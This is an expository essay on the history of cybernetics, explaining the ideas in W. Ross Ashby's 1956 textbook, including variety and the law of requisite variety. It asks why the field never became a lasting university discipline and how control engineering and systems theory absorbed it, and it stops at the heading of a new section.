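# Ashby's Cybernetics Textbook and the Discipline That Did Not Follow

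## Cybernetics before the textbook, and what makes a discipline

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener named it in 1948 after the Greek word for steersman, and for about ten years it attracted some of the best-known scientists in the United States and Britain. In 1956 an English psychiatrist, W. Ross Ashby, wrote a graded textbook for it. Even so, most Western universities never made it a lasting subject of study, and its problems, people and money went to control engineering, artificial intelligence and systems theory. To see why that is surprising, one has to know roughly what cyberneticians studied and what a field needs to outlive its founders.

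### Feedback

The central idea is feedback, an arrangement in which the result of an action returns as an input to the next action. A household thermostat set to 20 degrees switches the heater on when its sensor reads 17. As the room warms, the reading rises, and at 20 the thermostat switches the heater off. If someone then opens a window, the reading falls and the heater comes back on. A heater on a timer has no such loop and runs for its hour however warm or cold the room is. The thermostat contains no information about windows or weather. It responds only to the gap between the reading and the setting, so even this simple device can cope with disturbances its designer never thought of.

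This is negative feedback, because the loop shrinks the gap. Positive feedback widens it, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the sound builds to a howl.

Engineers had long used feedback loops. Steam engines had governors that held their speed steady, and the physicist James Clerk Maxwell published an analysis of governors in 1868. The cyberneticians added the claim that the same pattern, and possibly the same mathematics, also describes a body that keeps its blood sugar level, a hand that reaches for an object, and perhaps people in conversation. Wiener liked to argue from cases where control broke down. He saw ataxia, a loss of muscular coordination, as faulty feedback of the same kind that occurs in a badly adjusted machine.

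### From two papers to a bestseller

The field is usually traced to two papers of 1943. In "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology", the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow addressed an old problem. Animals clearly pursue goals, but explaining an action by its goal (teleology) seems to make a future event cause a present one. Umpleby (2008), in *A Brief History of Cybernetics in the United States*, describes their aim as explaining purposeful behavior using only Aristotle's efficient cause, the kind of cause that sets a thing moving. Feedback makes this possible. A thermostat's "goal" of 20 degrees is a present setting, and the heater responds to the present gap between that setting and the temperature reading, so no future event has to cause the heating. In the same years Wiener was working on a radar-guided anti-aircraft gun.

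The other paper, "A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity", was by the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the young logician Walter Pitts. They wanted to know how a network of nerve cells could give rise to the experience of having an idea. They treated each neuron as a unit that either fires, which stands for "true", or does not, which stands for "false", so that a network of neurons computes a formula in logic. Both papers gave mechanical accounts, the first of purpose and the second of thought, but neither depended on the other's methods.

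After the war most of these people met regularly. Between 1946 and 1953 the Josiah Macy, Jr. Foundation, a medical charity, paid for a series of conferences in New York on "Circular Causal and Feedback Mechanisms in Biological and Social Systems", chaired by McCulloch. After Wiener's book came out, Heinz von Foerster, a physicist from Vienna who edited the proceedings, suggested adding "Cybernetics" to the front of the title. Historians now call the whole series the Macy conferences on cybernetics. Only the last five meetings have published proceedings.

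Much of the excitement came from the mix of people who attended. Wiener and John von Neumann were mathematicians, Bigelow was an engineer, and Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson were anthropologists. Ashby and the neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter each came over from England at some point in the series. Britain had a smaller counterpart, the Ratio Club, a dining club of young psychiatrists, psychologists, physiologists, mathematicians and engineers that met from 1949 to 1958.

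None of them held a post in cybernetics, because no such posts existed. Wiener continued to teach mathematics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Mead remained an anthropologist. "People stayed in their home disciplines," as Umpleby puts it. After a Macy conference, guests returned to colleagues who judged work by the standards of their own field and expected help in training its students.

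Wiener's *Cybernetics: Or Control and Communication in the Animal and the Machine* appeared in 1948 and sold so well beyond the technical readership he had expected that in 1950 he followed it with *The Human Use of Human Beings*, a book for people without mathematics. Von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's book on the theory of games (1944) and Claude Shannon and Warren Weaver's on the mathematics of communication (1949) covered related subjects. Umpleby credits these two books and *Cybernetics* together with defining a new science of information and regulation.

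It would have been hard to teach a course from Wiener's book, though. Its second chapter uses Lebesgue's theory of integration to make statistical mechanics rigorous, and its third covers the theory of time series, before the chapter on feedback. The book also includes essays on Newtonian and Bergsonian time, how we recognize shapes, mental illness, and language and society. A physician would probably stop at the second chapter, and an engineer might not see how to use the seventh, on mental illness. The book has no exercises. The reviewer John Thurston wrote in 1949 that a layman could read it as easily as a scientist if he gave up on the formulas, but a student would need the formulas to learn the subject.

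### Why a good idea is not enough

The sociologists Joseph Ben-David and Randall Collins thought it a mistake to explain a field's success or failure by the strength or weakness of its ideas, as is usually done. In *Social factors in the origins of a new science* (1966), they asked why experimental psychology took off in Germany in the late nineteenth century and did not originate in France, Britain or the United States.

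Ben-David and Collins began by counting books, reviews and theoretical works on experimental and physiological psychology, and found 2 in the decade from 1797, 34 in the decade from 1857, 117 in the decade from 1877 and 246 in the decade from 1887. Other sciences have also grown slowly for a long time and then quickly. If good ideas were enough to produce more ideas, growth should speed up from the first good one. It does not, so either most ideas lead to nothing further, or even productive ideas need people to pass them on and find a use for them. They accept both explanations, but complain that historians nearly always choose the first, because hindsight makes it easy to find something wrong with an idea that led to nothing.

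In their account, the ideas for a new discipline are usually available for a long time and in several places. People follow up only those that offer, beyond intellectual interest, a possible new intellectual identity and, above all, a new occupation. One can predict the conditions under which people will see an idea that way. A new science therefore needs a new role that people can set out to fill.

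To tell whether such a role existed, Ben-David and Collins counted someone as a scientific psychologist only if that person did empirical work on the mind, had no other settled scientific identity (as a physiologist, say) and belonged to an active group. They then separated the early figures into forerunners and founders according to whether their students became psychologists. Francis Galton influenced British psychology a good deal, but he also worked on geography, chemistry, photography and statistics and left no school, so he is a forerunner. So is Gustav Fechner, whose measurements of sensation influenced several of the founders. Germany had five founders, among them Wilhelm Wundt, who opened a psychological laboratory at Leipzig in 1879. There are nine people on the British list, nearly all of whom built on Wundt or on another German founder, G. E. Müller.

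They explain why this happened in Germany by looking at careers. A German physiologist could get ahead by moving into another field, and speculative philosophy, whose academic standing was fairly low, had little defense against newcomers who promised to make the study of the mind experimental. Wundt was a physiologist who became a philosopher, and the new role came from combining the two fields. By contrast, Wiener and von Neumann of the Macy circle already had eminent positions in mathematics, and it is hard to see what either would have gained by leaving it.

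Historians of psychology have not accepted all of this. Ash (1980), in *Academic Politics in the History of Science*, strongly doubts that the explanation fits anyone but Wundt, and objects that Ben-David never says whether the German psychologists won the academic recognition they sought. Ash also traced the careers of Wundt's assistants, who numbered seventeen by 1909 according to Wundt. Five ended up teaching at Leipzig, four taught abroad, and only three got permanent positions at other German-speaking universities; the rest apparently left psychology. These results weaken any claim that one laboratory quickly launched a German profession. They are less of a problem for the test by pupils, but they add the condition that pupils must have positions to move into.

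The sociologist Jerry Jacobs (2021), in *The Critique of Disciplinary Silos*, defines a discipline as a broadly accepted field of study with its own degree-granting departments in many colleges and universities. By this definition, intellectual standing is not enough to make a field a discipline. In 2009 more than 850 American institutions offered degrees in physics, while 87 offered them in astronomy and another 32 in astrophysics. Astronomy is not generally considered a lesser science, but a university can do without an astronomy department much more easily than without a physics department.

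Jacobs builds on the work of Stephen Turner, who argues that a discipline is marked by an internal labor market, in which departments normally hire people with doctorates in their own field. Turner calls disciplines cartels for this reason, but he also sees a benefit in people with the same training being able to judge each other's work. He thinks interdisciplinary programs fail so often because they lack this market. Jacobs adds that scale matters because universities copy one another, so a field gets its own labor market only if it looks broad enough for most universities to want it.

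### The parts of a discipline

These accounts and the ordinary facts of university life suggest that a discipline has seven parts. Each is useful mainly because it supports the others.

1. An agreed core of problems, methods and results. Without one, nobody can say what an examination should cover, and a department cannot judge a candidate who trained somewhere else.
2. A textbook, which puts the core in an order that a beginner can follow. People who never met the founders can then learn the subject and teach it. (The historian Thomas Kuhn made textbooks central to his account of how sciences train recruits.)
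3. A degree, which certifies that someone has learned the core. It gives employers a label to hire by and the textbook a new set of readers every year.
4. Departments and chairs. They pay people to teach the degree and, just as important, replace those people when they retire.
5. Journals and societies. Referees and conferences show a hiring committee whose work is good, and they give scattered members a place to argue about the core and revise it.
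6. Steady funders, who support students and laboratories through the years before there are results. They can also move a field about. Jacobs cites the remark of Raymond Mack, in 1969, that research emphases in social science tend to go "where the money is", with medical sociology and the study of poverty as Mack's examples.
7. Employers who want the graduates. The universities themselves come first, but a large field usually needs others too. Jobs bring in students, and student numbers are what a department points to when it asks for another chair.

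This arrangement is a case of positive feedback. More doctorates mean more teachers, who produce more doctorates. The same feedback can shrink a discipline. If a department closes, its graduates lose posts they might have filled, journals lose authors, and the next student has a reason to choose another field.

### The position in 1956

By 1956 cybernetics had a publicly known name, several famous founders and, in Ashby's book, a textbook. Its timing also looked good. According to Jacobs, academic disciplines in their present American form date back no further than the Second World War, because earlier departments had too few staff to be centers of intellectual life. Cybernetics therefore appeared just as universities were building up the departments it would have needed.

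Cybernetics never acquired most of the other parts of a discipline. The Macy meetings had ended in 1953. The American Society for Cybernetics was not founded until 1964, and Umpleby attributes its founding less to the Macy tradition than to Cold War worry in Washington that the Soviet Union was getting ahead in the subject. Some American campuses started programs, but these usually closed when their founders retired or died, as one would expect in a field that depended on particular people and had no labor market to supply replacements.

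It was also unclear what the core of cybernetics was. Writers have defined it as a general theory of regulation, as the science or art of effective organization, and as the art of constructing defensible metaphors. In 1968, Mead recalled that the Macy group had hoped for a common language in which people from different fields could do research together, but "the whole thing fragmented."

In a passage headed "Cursed by Success?" in *Proliferation of Cybernetics in the 1950's and Beyond*, published on the society's website, Whitaker (2003) asks why North Americans now see cybernetics as "an esoteric anachronism" or a loose synonym for computers. He suggests that narrower fields which grew out of cybernetics became better known than their parent, and that people forgot where those fields had come from. Umpleby thinks the movement may never have come together. Both men write from inside the field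 (Umpleby took his doctorate at Illinois, its main American center, and later became the society's president), and neither has much doubt that the ideas were sound. They may be right, but Ben-David and Collins would have asked whether a student in 1956 could expect to earn a living as a cybernetician and train others to do the same. At most Western universities, a student could not expect this.

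## What Ashby's textbook taught and how it was received

Readers without mathematics could get a sense of cybernetics from Wiener, but they could not learn to do it. Ashby (1956) wrote *An Introduction to Cybernetics* for physiologists, psychologists and sociologists who wanted to use the subject in their own work but had put it off because they believed they would first need long training in electronics and advanced mathematics. Ashby disagreed. He argued that the basic ideas were simple and set out to explain them using only elementary algebra. A reader can skip the few remarks on calculus without losing the argument.

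Ashby was much like his readers. He had trained as a doctor and worked as a psychiatrist and pathologist, and for years he regarded his theoretical work as a private hobby. In 1956 he was director of research at Barnwood House, a mental hospital in Gloucester. At the end of the preface he says that his purpose throughout has been to find the principles for restoring normal function to a sick patient, an organism of "fearful complexity".

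He also wanted readers to reach "actual working mastery" of the subject. Exercises follow almost every topic, starting very easy and getting harder, with answers at the back and an asterisk on the few that need a special technique. In two early exercises, he asks what flag a cash register shows when the money inside does not change, and what cricketers call an over in which nobody scores. He included them because his system counts "no change" as a kind of change, and he knew that beginners tend to dismiss it.

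### Mechanism: what a system does next

Ashby begins with change, and he treats every change as a jump from one state to another. A state is any condition of a system that an observer could recognize if it came back. Real change is often smooth, but with jumps the reader can settle every question by counting, and Ashby points out that scientists nearly always take their readings at intervals anyway. A transformation is a list of states together with what each one turns into. Here is a small one in the style of his early chapters:

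| State now | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next state | b | c | c | b |

A system that starts at a goes to b, then to c, and stays there. One that starts at d also goes to b and then c. The state c is an equilibrium because the transformation turns c into itself. All four states lead to c, so they form one basin, a word Ashby takes from the way rain drains off a landscape.

The table is single-valued, meaning that each state has only one successor. It is also closed, meaning that every state in the lower row also appears in the upper row, so the system never reaches a state that has no entry. One exercise on closure concerns a chess player, Mr. C, whose rule gives his best move in every position except those in which the player is already mated. Mr. D hears that C's rule forms a closed transformation and offers to play him for a large stake. D is wise, because under a closed transformation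 C's moves can only lead to positions the rule covers. Those exclude the mated positions, so C can never checkmate anyone.

Ashby defines a determinate machine as anything that behaves like a closed, single-valued transformation. A clock fits the definition. So does the course of lobar pneumonia before sulfa drugs, when the lung passed through a regular series of stages from infection to health, and so does the courtship of the stickleback, in which each movement of the male triggers the next movement of the female, and vice versa. Neither the pneumonia nor the courtship example uses numbers. This helped his readers, because the mathematics of physics mostly dealt with smooth, linear systems, and Ashby thought living systems rarely were.

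A machine can also respond to its surroundings through an input, which determines which of several tables it follows. Suppose the four-state machine has a lever. With the lever at 1, it follows the table above. With the lever at 2, c goes to d and the other transitions stay the same, so the machine cycles through b, c and d forever.

This machine can be coupled to a second one that controls the lever. The second machine moves the lever to its other position whenever the first is at d, and otherwise leaves it alone. Each machine now affects the other, which is how Ashby defines feedback. If the first machine starts at a with the lever at 2, it goes to b, c and then d. From d it goes to b while the lever moves to 1, and then it goes to c and stops. The pair has eight possible states, and from every one it ends with the first machine at c and the lever at 1. Someone watching might well say that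 the pair was looking for c, although each machine contains only a list of which state follows which.

Ashby is less enthusiastic about feedback than Wiener's circle was. He finds the concept useful when two parts affect each other and nearly useless when there are more. If four parts all affect one another, they form twenty different loops, and knowing the properties of all twenty still does not tell an observer how the whole will behave. He also shows that positive feedback does not always make a system run away, as the usual rule of thumb predicts. Let x at the next step be half of the present y, and let y at the next step be half of the present x. The feedback is positive because raising either one raises the other, yet the system goes from (10, 10) to (5, 5) to (2.5, 2.5) and shrinks toward zero. Ashby advises following the states themselves, which always gives the right answer but can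 take a very long time.

Ashby tests stability in the same way, by displacing the system from its equilibrium, letting it run, and seeing whether it comes back. With the lever fixed at 1, a system pushed from c to a returns in two steps. The result can depend on the push. A pencil standing on its flat end may recover from a tilt of one degree but fall over at five, so Ashby insists that anyone who calls a system stable must say which disturbances they mean. He also reminds his medical readers that stability can be bad. In causalgia, a severe pain that can follow a nerve injury, the faulty nerve circuit has two stable conditions, one of them agonizing.

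Ashby uses these concepts to briefly explain the homeostat, a machine he built in 1948 to show how a brain might adapt. One half has four needles that move one another. The other half has a relay and four switches with 25 positions each, which gives 2 × 25 × 25 × 25 × 25 = 781,250 states, and the switch settings change how the needles interact. Ashby wired the relay so that the switches keep moving until the needles settle near the center. A coupled system is at rest only if each part is at rest under the conditions the other provides, so the homeostat can stop only when the needles are near the center. Ashby calls this a power of veto. The lever in the small example works in roughly the same way.

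The exercise that combines all this is a letter from the owner of a haunted house. The house has two noises, Singing and Laughter, and both are sounding. From one minute to the next, the Singing stays on or off as it was, unless he plays the organ while there is no Laughter, which reverses it. If he burns incense, the Laughter in the next minute copies what the Singing is doing now. Without incense, it does the opposite. He asks how to make the house quiet and keep it quiet.

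In the first minute he should burn no incense. Because the Singing is on, the Laughter stops. In the second minute he should play the organ, again without incense, which turns the Singing off and keeps the Laughter off. From then on he should burn incense and not play the organ. Ashby included this problem, which has nothing to do with physics, to show that cybernetics depends only on behavior being regular.

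### The black box

Unlike the owner of the haunted house, a doctor usually does not know the rules that govern a patient. Ashby calls a system known only by its inputs and outputs a black box. The term comes from electrical engineering, where an engineer may have to work out what is inside a sealed box by applying voltages at some terminals and taking readings at others. Ashby gives the example of secret bomb-sights that went wrong, when someone had to decide without opening them whether they were worth sending back for repair. He puts the psychologist with a rat in a maze and the clinician with a brain-damaged patient in the same position.

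The method is to vary the input, write down what happens, and look for regularities in the record. In his example the box has two possible inputs, α and β, and four possible outputs, f, g, h and j. Seventeen observations give sixteen transitions, and sorting them produces this table of next states:

| | From f | From g | From h | From j |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input α | f | j | j | f |
| Input β | h | not observed | h | f |

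The experimenter saw most of these transitions two or three times, and they came out the same each time, so on this evidence the box is a determinate machine. The gap in the table is permanent, though, because no transition leads to g. Once the box has left g, the experimenter cannot return it there to find out what β would have done. Ashby calls such a state inaccessible. Similarly, an animal that has learned something can never return to its state before learning, and psychologists get round this by using a new animal.

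If the table had not come out single-valued, the experimenter could have looked for a variable missing from the record, as a chemist might find that a reaction becomes predictable once he allows for traces of chloride. Or he could have given up on predicting each step and looked for regular averages.

Ashby concludes that everything an experimenter can learn about a black box is already in the record, and that the experimenter can only rearrange it. The record does not determine what is inside the box. A heavy wheel driven through a spring and slowed by a trough of liquid can respond exactly as an electrical circuit does. If their working parts were covered, nobody could tell them apart by any test. Ashby calls such systems isomorphic, and he welcomes the equivalence because an engineer can study whichever system is easier to handle.

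Ashby applies the same reasoning to memory. A visitor sees a friend's dog cringe whenever a car goes past, and the friend explains that a car ran over the dog six months ago. The visitor needs the past event to explain the behavior only because he cannot see the present state of the dog's brain. If he could see all of it, that would be enough. On this view, memory is partly something an observer assumes in order to fill a gap in what he can observe. A neurologist can accept this and still look for the trace the accident left, since that is an attempt to observe the brain's present state in full. But Ashby warns that what the neurologist finds may not look much like a memory.

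### Variety: counting what might happen

The rest of the book concerns what a system could do, as well as what it does. Ashby measures this by variety, which is the number of distinguishable states in a set, or the base-2 logarithm of that number, in bits. A pack of 52 cards has a variety of about 5.7 bits. A farmer who can tell eight breeds of chick apart (3 bits) and his wife, who can tell their sex (1 bit), can together sort chicks into sixteen kinds (4 bits). Ashby likes logarithms because they let him add the bits instead of multiplying the numbers of states.

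Variety depends on the observer. A signaler with two semaphore arms, each with eight positions, can make 8 × 8 = 64 signs. An observer too far away to tell one arm from the other can distinguish only 36.

Ashby uses the word "constraint" when a set has less variety than it might have had. Three lamps, each on or off, could show eight combinations. British traffic lights show only four, so the constraint reduces the variety from three bits to two. He finds constraint nearly everywhere. A law of nature is a constraint because it rules out most of what could be written down on paper as possible. An anti-aircraft predictor works only because an airplane cannot jump from one part of the sky to another. An animal can learn a maze only if the maze stays the same from day to day.

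Information also requires variety. Ashby imagines a prisoner whose wife asks to send him a cup of coffee. She may have agreed on a code with him beforehand, so that sugar, or a missing spoon, tells him whether the police have caught his confederate. The warder does not know the code, but he can block any message by putting in plenty of sugar, taking away the spoon and telling the prisoner that he has done so. The coffee then carries no message because it can arrive in only one way.

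The four-state machine shows how variety can fall over time. Suppose an observer knows the table with the lever at 1 but not the machine's state. At the start there are four possible states, or 2 bits of variety. After one step the machine must be at b or c, which is 1 bit, and after two steps it must be at c, which is 0 bits. The observer now knows the machine's state without having looked, but any message stored in the choice of starting state is lost. No single-valued table can increase the variety, because two states may lead to the same next state but one state cannot lead to two. Ashby extends the result to machines with inputs. Identical machines in different states tend to become more alike if they all receive the same sequence of inputs. He wonders whether this partly explains why boys of marked individuality come out of the same school resembling each other, and leaves the question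 for further research.

Variety counts only the possibilities, while entropy, the measure in Claude Shannon's theory of communication, also takes account of how often each one occurs. If a traffic light spent equal time on its four combinations, its entropy would be 2 bits, the same as its variety. If it spent half its time on one combination, a quarter on another and an eighth on each of the other two, its variety would still be 2 bits but its entropy would be 1.75. Shannon's term for constraint was redundancy. Ashby meant Part II to prepare readers for Shannon's own work, and its last chapter covers Markov chains, entropy and noise.

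### The law of requisite variety

In Part III, Ashby turns to regulation, beginning with survival. In his example, a mouse chased by a cat has survived whichever way its head is turned, and even if it has lost an ear, but not if it is in four pieces. Survival means that certain essential variables stay within a set of acceptable states. A regulator acts between disturbances and those variables to keep them within that set.

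A good regulator can be recognized by how little disturbance it lets through. To choose between two thermostatically controlled water baths, one would run both for a day and compare their temperature records. The better bath's record would not show when somebody poured in cold water. Similarly, a passenger with a very good pilot cannot tell whether it is windy outside.

Ashby treats regulation as a game to find out how good a regulator can be. One player, the disturbance D, chooses a row of a table. The other, the regulator R, sees the row and chooses a column. The entry where the row and column meet is the outcome. Suppose a draft cools a room by 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6 degrees, and a heater can raise the temperature by certain fixed amounts. The outcome is how many degrees too cold the room still is.

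| Heater settings available | Outcomes for drafts 1 to 6 | Different outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 only | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 6 |
| 0 and 3 | 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3 | 3 |
| 0, 2 and 4 | 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2 | 2 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |

No choice of two settings can get the number of outcomes below three. With the heater at any one setting, the six drafts give six different outcomes. Each outcome can therefore come from at most one draft per setting, and at most two drafts across two settings, so six drafts produce at least three outcomes. The same argument works for any numbers. If different disturbances give different outcomes under each fixed response, the number of outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses.

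Ashby reaches this result by working through the table one row at a time. To keep getting the same outcome, R must change columns at every row, because no column contains an outcome twice. When R runs out of columns, it must reuse one and accept a new outcome. Because the number of outcomes is a whole number, some extra responses don't reduce it. With six disturbances, four or five responses still leave at least two outcomes, and only a sixth can reduce them to one.

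In logarithms the division becomes a subtraction. If V stands for variety in bits and O for the outcomes, then

V(O) ≥ V(D) − V(R)

Ashby's law of requisite variety is that "only variety in R can force down the variety due to D", where R is the regulator and D is the set of disturbances. If there are six possible disturbances (about 2.58 bits) and the regulator has two responses (1 bit), at least 1.58 bits of variety remain, or three outcomes. Three responses (1.58 bits) leave at least 1 bit, or two outcomes, and six responses can reduce the result to a single outcome.

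He also proves a version for disturbances that arrive continually and with different frequencies. Here H is entropy, E is the outcome (the state of the essential variables), and H(R|D) is the uncertainty that remains about the response when one knows the disturbance:

H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R)

The joint uncertainty of D and R is the same in whichever order they are counted, so H(D) + H(R|D) = H(R) + H(D|R). The assumption, as before, is that for a fixed response the outcomes are at least as uncertain as the disturbances, so H(D|R) is no larger than H(E|R). Finally, H(R) + H(E|R) is the joint uncertainty of R and E, which cannot be more than H(R) + H(E). Together these steps give H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R). Because of the extra term H(R|D), a regulator whose responses vary at random does worse than one whose responses follow exactly from the disturbance.

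The law gives only a minimum number of outcomes, and a regulator with plenty of variety can still fail to reach it. A heater with settings of 0 and 10 has two responses, but the 10 always makes the room 4 to 9 degrees too hot, and the six drafts still lead to six different outcomes. Fewer outcomes are also not always better. With settings of 0 and 1, the regulator can cut the outcomes to three: 1, 3 and 5 degrees too cold. Anyone living in the room would do better to leave the heater at 1 all the time. There would then be six outcomes, from 0 to 5 degrees too cold, but the room would never be colder than under the other plan and would often be warmer. Because the law describes how far R can narrow the outcomes, not whether they are good, Ashby decides beforehand which outcomes are acceptable.

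The assumption also fails fairly often, as Ashby knew. One of his own tables has five disturbances and four responses. The third response leads to outcome a against four of the disturbances, and the second leads to a against the remaining one. R can therefore get a every time with two responses, although by the simple count two responses should leave at least three outcomes. The count does not apply because a appears four times in one column. If an outcome can appear up to k times in a column, the minimum falls to V(D) − log k − V(R). Physically, the world is absorbing some of the disturbances by itself. A tortoise's shell reduces many kinds of bites and blows to much the same negligible effect without the tortoise doing anything. The common summary of the law, that a regulator needs as many states as its environment, is true only if nothing else absorbs the disturbances and only one outcome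 is acceptable.

The regulator R must also receive information about which disturbance has occurred, or it cannot respond correctly. Ashby therefore restates the law to say that a regulator's capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a communication channel. He connects this with Shannon's theorem that the amount of noise a correction channel can remove from a message is limited by the amount of information the channel can carry.

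One exercise describes a general facing ten enemy divisions, each of which can maneuver with a variety of a million bits a day. His ten signalers each send 60 letters a minute for eight hours at 2 bits a letter, so they can bring him only 576,000 bits of intelligence a day about an enemy with a variety of ten million. Even if his intelligence were complete, he could dictate only 500 bits a minute for twelve hours, or 360,000 bits, so complete regulation would still be impossible.

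Ashby's boldest application of the law of requisite variety is to Hitler. People commonly regarded Hitler's control over Germany as total, but Ashby says that by the law it amounted to "1 man-power". He adds that only the future can test this claim and that its main virtue is being exact. The claim does not seem exact, because millions of people can carry out one order, and the number of disturbances a dictator has to deal with depends on how many differences matter to him. Applying the law would require a table of the disturbances, responses and outcomes, which nobody had for Germany.

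Ashby emphasizes that the law of requisite variety "owes nothing to experiment". It is a theorem about how entries can be arranged in a rectangular table, so no new device or discovery could overturn it. He admits that it is obvious in simple cases. For example, a press photographer with twenty subjects that need different exposures and distances must have a camera with at least twenty settings. The law ought to be most useful for brains and economies, where intuition fails, but in those cases the table is hardest to write down.

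### Translations, reviews and courses

The book spread quickly. In 1957 Chapman & Hall printed a second impression, and Russian and French translations came out. Translations followed in Spanish (1958), Czech, Polish and Hungarian (1959), German (1965), and Bulgarian and Italian (1966). Five of the nine translations were into languages of the Soviet bloc. Methuen published a second English edition in 1964 with the text and preface unchanged.

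Most of the reviews were favorable. W. Grey Walter welcomed the book in the *British Medical Journal* in 1957, as did F. H. George in *Science Progress* when the second edition appeared. Donald MacKay, who had done early work on information theory, reviewed it in *Nature*. He found Ashby's account of the decay of variety "particularly illuminating" and praised how clearly Ashby explained his own usage of terms such as "system", "model" and "black box". All three reviewers were cyberneticians. Reviews from outside the field were more mixed, including those by the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce in *Operations Research* and J. R. Ullmann in the *Mathematical Gazette*. Ullmann was uneasy about finding philosophical claims in an otherwise rigorous mathematical text. These reviews are too few to prove much, but they suggest that the book was best received by people who already liked the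 subject.

The most specific complaint was that Ashby had invented new terms where good ones already existed. MacKay, despite his praise for the book, and Jerome Rothstein, in *The Scientific Monthly*, both made this objection. Critics cited "components with independence" for degrees of freedom, "decaying variety" for entropy, and "transmission of variety" for transmission of information.

The complaint is only partly fair, because Ashby does use the term "degrees of freedom", and "components with independence" is part of his explanation of it. He defines it as the number of independent components that would give the same variety, and he sets exercises on it, including one that compares a chameleon's eyes, which move separately, with a human's. He also uses entropy, both in the chapter on Shannon and in the proof of his own law. The decay of variety differs slightly from entropy because it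 involves no probabilities, although anyone who knew Shannon's theory would have recognized the result. The critics have a better case on "transmission of variety". A physiologist who learned that phrase would have had to translate it before he could read an engineer's paper or talk to the engineer about it.

It is harder to show that universities taught from the book than that people read it. Ashby's own teaching post came later, when he moved to Illinois in 1960. A free electronic edition has been available since 1999 with the permission of his estate, and Masaryk University in the Czech city of Brno has a copy on its information system, apparently for a course in autumn 2024. That course shows that a teacher can still use the book, but not that students were regularly examined on it in the late 1950s. The preface gives no sign that Ashby expected them to be. He writes as if to a professional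 studying alone, who checks his own answers.

### What a reader could do next

Someone who worked through all the exercises would have learned to ask good questions about a patient, an ant colony or a firm. They would ask which states they could distinguish, which states followed which, and whether their record was long enough to show that the behavior was regular. If something stayed constant, they would ask what was disturbing it, and whether a regulator was responding to the disturbances or the disturbances were dying out before they reached it. Few physiologists or sociologists of 1956 would have learned to ask these questions in that order.

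The book is weaker as a source of research problems. Ashby says that the theory of simplified models belongs to the future and that the theory of boxes one can only partly observe is "little explored". He thinks that a proper theory of very large systems is mainly a matter of time and labor. He also wonders whether the cerebral cortex contains patterns of activity that spread by setting off more of the same. These are interesting, but most are broad areas, and a doctoral student needs a smaller problem and a way to tell whether it has been solved.

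Some of the problems in the book did turn into research. In 1970 Ashby and M. R. Gardner simulated large systems with varying amounts of interconnection to find the point at which they stop being stable. The question goes back to the book's chapters on coupling and stability, and one can see it as an exercise that had become too big for pencil and paper. Their paper led Robert May to ask whether large ecosystems could be stable, and his 1972 paper became a starting point for a line of work in ecology. Also in 1970, Roger Conant and Ashby published a theorem that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. George Klir and Klaus Krippendorff later developed Ashby's 1964 paper on constraint into a method for analyzing data with many variables. But it took Ashby himself or someone of unusual ability to extract these problems from the book, and May's results went to another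 science.

Readers of the book needed only paper, a pencil and, for some exercises, a pack of cards. This made it cheap to learn from, but it left new cyberneticians without a laboratory technique of their own. The black-box method applies to any system but quickly becomes impractical as systems grow. A brain has billions of cells, but even a system of twenty on-off switches has 1,048,576 states, and an experimenter who saw a new one every second would need about twelve days to go through them all under a single input.

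Ashby knew this and advised asking simpler questions. An astronomer studying a cluster of 20,000 stars, for example, asks whether it will contract into a ball or spread out into a disc, without trying to find the path of every star. Ashby hoped that recent mathematics, particularly topology, would make this kind of psychology possible. This suggested to a psychologist in 1956 where to look, but he would have had to invent the method himself.

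Ashby's book was not intended to lead to a career in cybernetics, and it did not. He promised readers techniques they could apply to "their own speciality", which assumes that they had one. Physiologists who read it remained physiologists, just as the guests at the Macy conferences had stayed in their own fields. The book was easy to adopt because readers did not have to give anything up to use it, but using it well did not make them cyberneticians by the test of Ben-David and Collins. A student who read it at twenty and wanted to go further would have had to enroll in another subject, and would probably have found that engineers were already teaching much of the material on control in their own way.

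## Control engineering and systems theory divide the subject

By 1956, engineers had been working on feedback for about thirty years, mostly for telephone companies, factories and armed forces, and those teaching control had not learned about it from cybernetics. Ashby had combined a mathematics of regulation with the claim that the same concepts apply to machines, animals and societies. Engineers needed the mathematics, but they had a version that suited them better. The general claim appealed most to a group around the Viennese biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy, who thought cybernetics was too narrow to support it.

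### Feedback before cybernetics

In 1927 Harold Black, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, realized that feeding part of an amplifier's output back into its input in reverse would reduce distortion. Such amplifiers sometimes oscillated by themselves, and in 1932 his colleague Harry Nyquist published a way to predict this from measurements made with the feedback disconnected. Other engineers were building servomechanisms, devices that make a heavy object such as a gun turret follow a small movement such as the turn of a dial. Factories were buying automatic controllers for temperature and pressure.

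The war brought these people together. According to a summary of Stuart Bennett's history of the period by the IET, a British engineering institution, work on tracking aircraft combined many separate ideas into what engineers now call classical control theory, which dominated the field through the 1950s. Abramovitch and Franklin (2004), in *The story of the IEEE Control Systems Society*, also emphasize wartime servomechanism problems. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) opened a Servomechanisms Laboratory in 1940, and Albert Hall wrote a book there in 1943 on designing such systems, but the authorities restricted its circulation.

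Textbooks followed once the secrecy ended. LeRoy MacColl and Hendrik Bode, both of Bell Laboratories, published theirs in 1945. Hubert James, Nathaniel Nichols and Ralph Phillips published *Theory of Servomechanisms* in 1947, a year before Wiener's *Cybernetics*. By the time Ashby's book appeared, students could take a control course as part of a degree in electrical, mechanical or chemical engineering, then work for an aircraft company or an instrument maker. Control seldom had its own department and did not need one, because the engineering departments already offered posts, degrees and links to employers.

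Some of cybernetics passed into control engineering, notably Wiener's wartime mathematics for predicting a signal mixed with noise. But Wiener had taken the analysis of feedback from engineers and applied it to the nervous system.

### One heater described in two ways

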